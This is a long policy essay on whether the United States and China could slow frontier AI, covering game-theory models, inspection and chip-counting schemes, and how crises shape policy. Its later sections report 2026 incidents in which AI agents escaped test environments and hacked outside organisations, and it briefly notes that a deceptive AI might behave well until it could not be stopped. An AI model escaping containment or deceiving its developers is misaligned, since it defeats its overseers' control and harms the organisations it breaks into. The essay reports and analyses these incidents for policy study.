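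These proposals would probably do more to restrain companies than to restrain presidents. Under ControlAI's design, the president would still nominate the commissioners and choose the chair. Staggered terms protect a commission only if the president cannot dismiss its members. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed removal only for cause.

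The AI Futures Project wants a regulator that resists capture and that "existing power structures" would have reason to empower. These aims conflict, because a president gains least from an agency that nobody can capture. The best time to create one may be when neither party knows which of them will hold the White House next, since each would then have reason to fear an agency that served the president.

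### Power without a slowdown

Leaving AI alone would not keep power dispersed either. If one company or government built superintelligence first, it might gain more power over everyone else than any inspector would have under Plan A. Kokotajlo's group argues that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives to Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how developers trained it. The group makes an exception for a complete shutdown.

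How convincing this is depends mostly on how close superintelligence is. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with Plan A's detractors if AI were certain to remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to its supporters if superintelligence were likely by 2030. He does not know which is true. Someone who expects AI to remain ordinary compares Plan A with life today and sees a dangerous new set of government powers, while someone who expects superintelligence soon compares it with a world in which a few people control machines that can outdo everyone else, or in which nobody controls them.

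The design of a slowdown matters on either view. Buterin points out that Plan A's ultimate threat, in which either side could disable the other's compute but would expect to lose its own, would let a few governments stop AI for everybody, but none could easily stop it only for its enemies. A power that also hurts its user is less tempting to abuse than one with exemptions, although a leader might still threaten to use it.

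Within one country, the people who approve AI models don't have to own any. Carlsmith compares them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes without building them. The United States and China have no such neutral authority between them, and the two governments would have to judge each other's AI while competing to build it.

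## Why the United States and China might or might not agree

No authority stands above the two governments, so each would have to choose between holding back and racing without knowing for certain what the other was doing. Game theorists analyse such choices by scoring the possible outcomes. For either country, let *a* be its score if both hold back, *b* if it alone races, *c* if both race, and *d* if it alone holds back. The prospects for a deal depend heavily on how leaders in Washington and Beijing rank these outcomes.

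### Two models of the race

A country is in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies if it would most like to race while its rival holds back (*b* > *a*) and would rather race than fall behind (*c* > *d*). It then scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. The companies can ask a government for a law that binds them all, but no higher authority can bind both countries. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still score higher by racing. An agreement can hold only if something changes the scores, such as a high chance of getting caught breaking it.

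The other standard model is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Here joint restraint is the best outcome of all (*a* > *b*), but a country would still rather race than fall behind. Each wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* if it holds back and *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* if it races. Holding back is at least as good when

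*p* ≥ (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))

With *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two-thirds. A government would race if it thought its rival had a 60% chance of holding back, but would hold back if it thought the chance was 70%, even though it wanted the same outcome in both cases.

The model that fits depends mostly on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Suppose each country values joint restraint at 10 and being first to superintelligence at 16 if the AI stays under control. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A country that races alone is sure to be first, and if both race, each has an even chance.

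| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe (invented figures) | Score for racing alone (*b*) | Score if both race (*c*) | Model | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 7.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | No chance is high enough |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | Trust dilemma | 67% |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | Trust dilemma | 25% |

With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the danger passes 37.5%. Leaders who put the danger below that would cheat on a deal if they could get away with it, while those who put it higher would keep the deal if they trusted the other side to. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" belongs in the top row, since it implies a huge prize and leaves out the danger. Amodei fears both AI and a Chinese lead. A strong fear of falling behind means a low *d*, which raises the threshold, so someone who takes the danger very seriously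 can still demand a lot of reassurance.

A country's lead also affects whether it wants a deal. Suppose the United States had a 75% chance of winning a two-sided race. If the danger were 10%, racing would be worth 10.8 to the United States, slightly more than joint restraint, so it would turn down even a deal that China was certain to keep. The same race would be worth only 3.6 to China, which would therefore gain much more from joint restraint. The leading country has to be more worried about AI than the trailing one to want the same deal.

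These models treat the decision as a single choice, but real governments would choose again every year, and the temptation to break a deal could grow the longer it lasted.

### What China's government says it wants

Chinese leaders have often talked about keeping AI under control but rarely about slowing it down. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has urged faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

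Such statements commit China to very little, but the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, argues that the party's core interest is staying in power, and that an AI that escaped control and caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that party leaders feel able to manage Chinese companies and worry more about an American company releasing something dangerous under pressure from investors. If that guess is right, Beijing has a stronger reason to want limits on American AI than to accept limits on its own.

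People who build and advise on AI in China have mostly rejected a slowdown. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks American companies were reporting and should speed up (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He added that once they reached the Americans' level, they might come to feel the same way (IT之家, 2026, *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”*). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

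If Xu is right, Chinese companies might become more willing to slow down as their models improve. But better models would also bring China closer to winning the race, making a tie less attractive. For now, American controls on advanced chips are slowing Chinese companies against their will. Tencent said in November that it would delay its next model, and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

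Those controls are also the main reason Beijing distrusts American calls for restraint. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but he also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales so that America would stay ahead. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. Days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would mean if the United States kept denying China the chips it needs.

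Before the September summit, China's state television set two conditions for talks. The two sides would have to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show that its rules also bound American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since an Illinois law already requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Agreeing on what counts as a security threat would be much harder, because Washington regards China's AI progress as one.

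### Lessons from nuclear arms talks

China's record on nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that it would sign an AI deal. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. In July 2024 it broke off talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump said he raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and got a very positive response, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). But Xi did discuss nuclear arms with Trump and Vladimir Putin in November, at their first three-way meeting (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026).

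China's reasons for refusing nuclear arms control may not apply to AI. A treaty that held each country near its current number of warheads would keep China in third place, and inspections would help a stronger enemy find China's weapons. Plan A would remove the American lead in AI by offering China an equal ceiling. Amodei's approach would seem more like a nuclear freeze to China, because it would slow AI but preserve that lead. China could therefore reject Amodei's approach and still be interested in Plan A.

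The Taiwan episode is more worrying for any AI deal. China ended the nuclear talks over a dispute unrelated to their progress. A decade-long slowdown would probably have to survive several such disputes.

### A tie, or a chance to catch up

Astral Codex Ten argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that China would gain from a slowdown for this reason, but conclude that America should refuse one. They expect Beijing to sign, cheat and catch up while American courts make American companies comply with the agreement. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents.

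Both arguments can be right. In the invented example with a 10% danger, China would score 3.6 from a race it would probably lose, 10 from a tie and 14.4 from racing in secret while America held back. It would therefore gain from an honest deal, but it would gain more by cheating. The value of a deal to the United States depends on whether it could catch the cheating in time, and the interwar case doesn't settle that. The Allies knew about many of Germany's violations, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves blame a lack of will to enforce the treaty. That supports stronger enforcement at least as much as it supports refusing to sign.

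The claim that China already wants AI arms control also fits rather poorly with events in 2026. Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked the September calls for a slowdown, which Beijing might have welcomed if it saw a slowdown as an easy way to catch up. The attacks are weak evidence against the claim, though, because Amodei's proposal came with chip controls that no Chinese government would accept.

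Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations for the AI talks, made the opposite prediction. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8, according to the Center for American Progress. On present evidence, he is probably right that China would not match an American pause out of goodwill. His argument applies less to a joint pause with inspections and some relief from chip controls, which neither government has publicly offered the other.

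How much ground the United States would lose by pausing also matters. In November Bessent said that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese models are much closer to American ones, and Scher and colleagues estimated that China would catch up around six months into an American pause. But a country short of chips may struggle to pull ahead after it catches up. So the United States might be able to tolerate a unilateral pause of a few months even if China raced on, but almost certainly not one of several years.

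### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

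After the November meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement. China's account of the May visit similarly left out Trump's nuclear proposal. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

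None of these steps limits how capable AI can become or how fast it improves, but they may still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Officials would also know whom to call if an AI escaped control in one country. But the channel is weak evidence that either government wants to slow down, because countries set up hotlines with rivals they intend to keep competing with, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

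Three days before Trump and Xi met at the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Xi met Trump anyway, so chip controls do not rule out talks. They might still rule out an agreement to slow down, because China would be promising not to build something that the United States was already trying to stop it from building.

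### The deal each leader could sell at home

Even if Trump and Xi, or their successors, wanted a slowdown, they would need support at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. Putnam called all the agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

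Suppose the only issue is how long American chip controls last after a slowdown begins. The Senate would approve a treaty only if the controls stayed for at least five years, and the Chinese leadership would accept two at most. No treaty can satisfy both, even if each president privately favours three. If the Senate lowered its minimum to one year, both sides would accept any period from one to two years.

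A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified, is probably small. Putnam pointed out that a small win-set can help a negotiator. An American president could truthfully tell Xi that the Senate would reject any treaty without intrusive inspections. But a small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and cannot keep it. Chinese negotiators have reason to fear this because the next American president can withdraw from a treaty.

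Xi needs no votes from an independent legislature. He does need the security services, the army and companies to let foreigners into places they would rather keep closed, but he could probably overrule them. This gives him more freedom to sign than an American president has. It also makes it hard for foreigners to tell which Chinese objections are real and which are bargaining positions, and it would let him drop the policy later without much opposition.

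Concessions that build support for a deal in one country tend to weaken it in the other. Easing chip controls would help Xi show that a slowdown was not meant to contain China, but American senators would see it as arming a rival. Letting American inspectors into Chinese laboratories would reassure the senators but alarm China's security services. Domestic rules for American companies are one of the few steps that might help in both countries. They would answer the Chinese state broadcaster's complaint that Washington wants rules only for others, and most American voters already support them.

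Even the current truce between the United States and China depends on domestic politics. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw shifting politics in Washington, new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to it. An agreement on AI would require far more of both countries.

### How verification changes political will

Inspection can make leaders more willing to sign because it changes the scores as well as the level of trust. In the example with scores of 10, 8, 4 and 0, racing alone might be worth 6 instead of 8 if inspectors would probably catch a cheat early. A country whose rival cheated would have time to respond, so it might score 3 instead of 0. The threshold then falls from two-thirds to 1 / (4 + 1), or one-fifth, so leaders could rationally sign even if they think the other side will probably cheat.

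But inspections can also frighten the country being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason countries build weapons they would be better off without. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but what it reveals may also help an enemy attack. Inspectors searching Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, for example, could also learn about sites and defences that protected its government. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough for one side and safe for the other. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the great-power arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

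AI seems hard to inspect without exposing secrets. An inspector who can tell whether a company is running a forbidden training method may also learn how to use it. An inspector in a military data centre might see which weapons the AI is helping to design, or find a flaw that would let hackers in.

#### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes that the United States and China use human inspectors to verify a deal, an approach it calls whole-lab inspection. Many experts have assumed that a deal must wait for technology that can check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, which could take years to develop. Under the article's proposal, the two countries would not have to wait for it.

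American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to each other's frontier companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and computing records. Companies already log their experiments to keep track of chips, so governments would mostly be giving inspectors access to existing systems. AI agents could search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person. Inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research autonomously, or a limit on how much the later stages of training may improve a model's abilities.

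The article responds to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by arguing that the companies have few secrets left to lose. Employees move between competitors, discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems and publish research. China could also bribe or coerce staff, or hack the companies. If it can already steal most of what it wants, letting its inspectors in would reveal little more.

That argument probably understates how much inspections would reveal. American officials have complained loudly about Chinese companies copying American models, which suggests there is still something to protect. Theft also takes time and misses things, while an inspector would see a new method on the day researchers tried it. The country with better methods would reveal more. The article compares its inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but reading a company's code might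 show inspectors how to build its models, while counting warheads doesn't show anyone how to build them.

Plan A instead requires frontier training centres to publish their methods, so inspections would expose much less. American companies would give up a lot, but they would do so once and openly. Neither approach solves the problem for armed forces, which would still have secrets in their data centres.

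#### Chips that nobody can find

Inspectors inside known companies would miss a secret project elsewhere, so both AI Frontiers and Plan A rely on counting chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could compare the manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres. Satellite images and electricity use would provide further checks.

Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of chips, which would leave a secret programme with about one chip for every 66 traced. If that is right, a government that cheated would not win quickly, and this matters more to a nervous rival than whether inspectors could find every chip. However, the estimate is a forecast about a system that nobody has built, and the present record of tracking chips is poor. Dodge and Hochberg note that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over allegedly misrepresenting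 the final destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review also found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services.

These cases arose while the United States was trying to keep chips out of China and the Chinese government had no reason to help. Under a deal, both governments would have agreed to open their records. Counting chips will probably get harder as China makes more of its own, because the United States would then depend on Chinese factories for the figures. This is a reason to start counting before negotiators agree on anything else.

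Dodge and Hochberg think verification would fail even with a perfect count of the hardware, because one model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no visible change in it. (They say that Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a good argument against a treaty banning harmful uses of AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves records that an inspector could read, at least until better algorithms make such runs small enough to hide.

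### Arguments for restraint from national security

Some writers argue that restraint is in each country's own security interest. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the usual argument for an American race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, it has strong reason to stop the United States from building it first, by war if necessary. Racing would also leave less time to make the AI controllable. If the United States won, whoever controlled the system might no longer need to answer to voters or courts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the belief that motivates the race also makes it self-defeating, and that the two countries are in a trust dilemma.

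The argument is persuasive to leaders who think superintelligence is close and would be decisive and hard to control. Many leaders accept only part of this. A president might believe that AI will decide the balance of power but trust American engineers to control it, which leads back to the prisoner's dilemma. A country with a long lead might hope to build superintelligence before its rival could react. Even in a trust dilemma, each government has to believe that the other sees things the same way, and Chinese experts who call development paramount give Washington little reason to think so.

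A harsher argument relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that no major power would let a rival approach AI dominance. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and attack its data centres if nothing else worked. Because each side could expect this, both might hold back. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks also suggested the idea behind whole-lab inspection, and AI Frontiers treats sabotage as the fallback if either country shuts the inspectors out.

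Deterrence of this kind needs no trust and no Senate votes, but each side must be able to see how close the other is to succeeding. AI development has no event as visible as a missile launch, so a government might act too late or attack a project that was years from success. Sabotage may achieve little once developers have copied a model to many places. The victim could also respond to an attack on its data centres with missiles. Governments that expected such attacks would try to spread out, bury and conceal their data centres, which would make a later deal harder to verify.

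## How crises change what governments will accept

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other a joint slowdown, but a frightening event could change what both would accept. People who expect this often talk about a "warning shot", an AI incident that causes harm or alarm but not catastrophe. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, argues that lasting international rules for AI may emerge only from a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse for governments than cooperation. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how shocks lead to laws, and their work suggests that a shock achieves little unless much else is already in place.

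### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to regard a condition as a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts in the public mood change what leaders are willing to risk. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window.

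The political opportunity created by a crisis tends to be brief. Sympathetic officials leave, or an early defeat discourages further attempts. Politicians may also decide that they have dealt with the problem after doing very little, so passing a weak law can prevent a stronger one.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the shocks that open some of these windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. One example is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after this one. Environmental groups and draft bills already existed when the ship ran aground. Birkland found that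 earthquakes and hurricanes did less to change policy debates, partly because fewer organised groups were ready to use them.

### Three routes to a slowdown

Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, describes three ways a government might come to slow AI. In the first, ordinary worries about jobs, privacy, fraud and children's safety could grow until politicians restrict AI to win votes. Fear of extinction might play little part. But voters may object only to the AI they encounter, and companies could then keep building stronger models for their own research.

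The second route requires leaders to believe that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A warning shot or a convincing demonstration might persuade them, or one president might become very worried. The third route is the national security argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Futerman has argued for this route himself but considers it fragile, because it fails if security officials accept only part of the argument or suspect that China has hidden data centres.

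Leaders securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Other concerns, such as jobs or civil liberties, then count for less. If leaders present AI itself as the threat, the exceptional measures might include a treaty with a rival. If they present China as the threat, the measures will more likely be secrecy, government money for data centres and fewer safety rules.

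Futerman therefore doubts that the danger falls steadily as a government learns more about AI. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry may let public worries slow its development, and one that fully understands how hard superintelligence is to control may stop out of fear. A government between these two, which grasps how powerful AI could be but sees a rival state as the main threat, has the strongest reason to race. Futerman concedes that awareness is a loose concept, since it combines knowing about superintelligence, making it a priority and fearing it. Leaders in a trust dilemma could also understand the danger perfectly and race anyway.

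If he is right, the kind of crisis matters as much as its size. A terrorist attack using AI would frighten people, but many would conclude that their country needed better AI to defend itself. It would be harder to blame a foreign enemy if an AI system acted against its own developer's wishes.

### How nuclear shocks turned into decisions

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, years sooner than American intelligence had predicted. The United States then had to decide whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. On January 31, 1950, President Truman met his senior advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether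 the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and told the advisers to go ahead.

The shock sped up weapons development for several reasons. The Communists had just won the civil war in China, and members of Congress and military leaders were pressing for the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had suggested mutual restraint, but no government had drafted an agreement or opened talks on one. Truman also saw the Soviet Union as the danger, which fits Futerman's argument. Both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955.

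On August 5, 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the campaign for a ban had begun in earnest in 1954, when fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and diplomats had been negotiating since 1958. Seven weeks before the crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed a ban limited to the same three environments, and the Soviet Union had rejected it.

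The crisis seems to have made both leaders keener to reach an agreement, but in early 1963 the talks stalled over inspections to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or secret tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted seven. On June 10, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. On July 2, Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, so neither side needed inspectors. Negotiators finished the text within the month, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 in September.

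Kennedy had wanted a test ban before the Cuban missile crisis, and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West. The crisis probably advanced an agreement that both men already had some reason to want. The two countries also gave up fairly little, since they could keep improving their weapons with underground tests, whereas a drastic AI slowdown would require governments to give up much more.

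No single shock caused Ronald Reagan's turn towards arms talks. He took office in 1981 and expanded the American arsenal, and a mass movement grew, demanding that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Most of the states that voted on a freeze that autumn supported it, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, but he faced re-election in 1984.

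Several alarming events followed within three months. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert in case it was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

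On January 16, 1984, Reagan called for dialogue with Moscow and for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this speech marked a real change, caused largely by the war scare, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Other explanations are that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons, that his military build-up let him negotiate from strength, and that his secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted talks. No treaty followed until December 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, much as Reagan had proposed in November 1981.

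The freeze campaigners helped make arms control politically attractive without getting the policy they asked for. Something similar could happen to campaigners for an AI pause if a frightened president adopted whatever proposal advisers already had, such as Amodei's pacing plan.

Leaders in 1962 and 1983 also knew what they were afraid of, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. No comparable event has shown what superintelligence could do, so a warning about it would be easier to dispute.

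### Two AI shocks in 2026

The first shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. The White House ordered a voluntary testing programme under the National Security Agency. On June 12, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class, and in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. They were responding mainly to what hackers and foreign states might do with the AI, so the episode followed Futerman's national security route, but it did not lead to a general slowdown.

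The second shock came from AI models that broke into other organisations' systems without being told to attack anyone. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then said its models had entered the systems of three organisations. State legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the OpenAI incident "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

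#### What changed in Washington

On July 23, almost immediately after that month's disclosures, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits, arrived the same day. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill. They had published that draft before the disclosures, so the incidents cannot have inspired it, but the incidents gave other legislators a reason to read it.

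More pressure followed over the next two months. House Democrats sent the two companies letters, with 51 signatures in total, asking how the agents had escaped and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Hawley opened an investigation. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts made binding government standards necessary. By December, the proposed bills were stronger than those of the summer. None would override tougher state laws, which Hashim and colleagues saw as "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

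The administration changed its language more than its policy. At the end of September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His new task force includes some of the most senior people in the government, with Carter listing the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. But the accord with the companies was voluntary, no AI safety bill reached the House floor in September, and Trump still spoke of a race to win. Futerman's description of a half-aware government fits fairly well with a president who thinks AI will decide which country wins but dismisses the warnings about controlling it.

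Public opinion hardly moved either, judging by polls taken in February and September, before and after the disclosures, on whether AI was advancing too fast. The incidents may have had little effect on people because they did not resemble the disasters Birkland studied. They damaged a few organisations' computer systems, hurt nobody physically, and became public when the companies chose to announce them. According to a letter from Blumenthal (2026), an OpenAI employee told *Time* that from outside the incident felt like "a big warning shot", but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

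It is also hard to say how much of the political reaction the incidents caused. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that the backlash in Washington reached a new high in September, after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown the same month. The incidents probably made these warnings more believable, but without the warnings, the incidents might have remained a computer security story.

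#### What changed in Brussels

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, that requires developers of advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, soon after the disclosures. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether their agents had hit organisations in Europe. It could open formal investigations in December or January and fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

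However, the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this work. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether it does. Even if the Commission wins, it would punish careless testing without limiting how fast anyone develops AI.

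Europe has these powers partly because of an earlier period of political interest in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that after ChatGPT's success in 2023, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, so European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill already under consideration. The United States had no such bill close to passage, and interest in Washington had faded by the time the next shock came.

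#### Which condition was missing

| Possible response to the July incidents | Recognised problem | Ready proposal | Favourable political moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audits and incident reports | Yes, in both parties | Yes, from June | No: House leaders scheduled no vote |
| Drastic US slowdown | Partly: many saw a failure of security, fewer a reason to stop | Drafts such as MIRI's, with little support in Congress | No: Trump and House leaders opposed it |
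| EU investigations | Yes | Yes, a law in force | Yes: the Commission could act without new legislation |

Mild rules in the United States lacked only the right political moment, but a drastic slowdown lacked more. Detailed plans for one existed, but legislators had not debated them for years, as they had oil spills and nuclear tests. Many people who accepted that companies had tested their agents carelessly could also ask for better tests rather than a slowdown. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, observed that lawmakers had no settled response to serious incidents that did not threaten an immediate catastrophe.

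The window may still be open. The test ban came more than nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and a new Congress with a Democratic House majority meets in January. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the window felt wide open, but feared that a weak bill Anthropic was circulating could close it. The voluntary accord could also close it, because it lets politicians say they have acted.

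### Warnings that come late, and rules made in panic

A strategy that depends on a warning shot fails if no sufficient warning comes. An AI capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until nobody could stop it. Warnings could also worsen so gradually that people get used to them. The OpenAI employee's remark suggests that this had already begun inside the company.

A warning might also come too late to use. After the Cuban crisis, negotiators took about nine months to reach an agreement, even though they already had a draft and didn't have to arrange inspections. The monitoring technology for Plan A would need another one to two years of work. If governments took these steps one after the other at the same pace, the warning would have to arrive 21 to 33 months before the danger. They could save time by building the monitoring technology in advance, or by sending human inspectors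 into the companies while engineers finished it.

Hasty responses can also do harm. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what the law allowed. The Fable order of June 2026 is a smaller example. Bullock objects that officials, caught by surprise, had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, but does not say whether restricting the model was wise.

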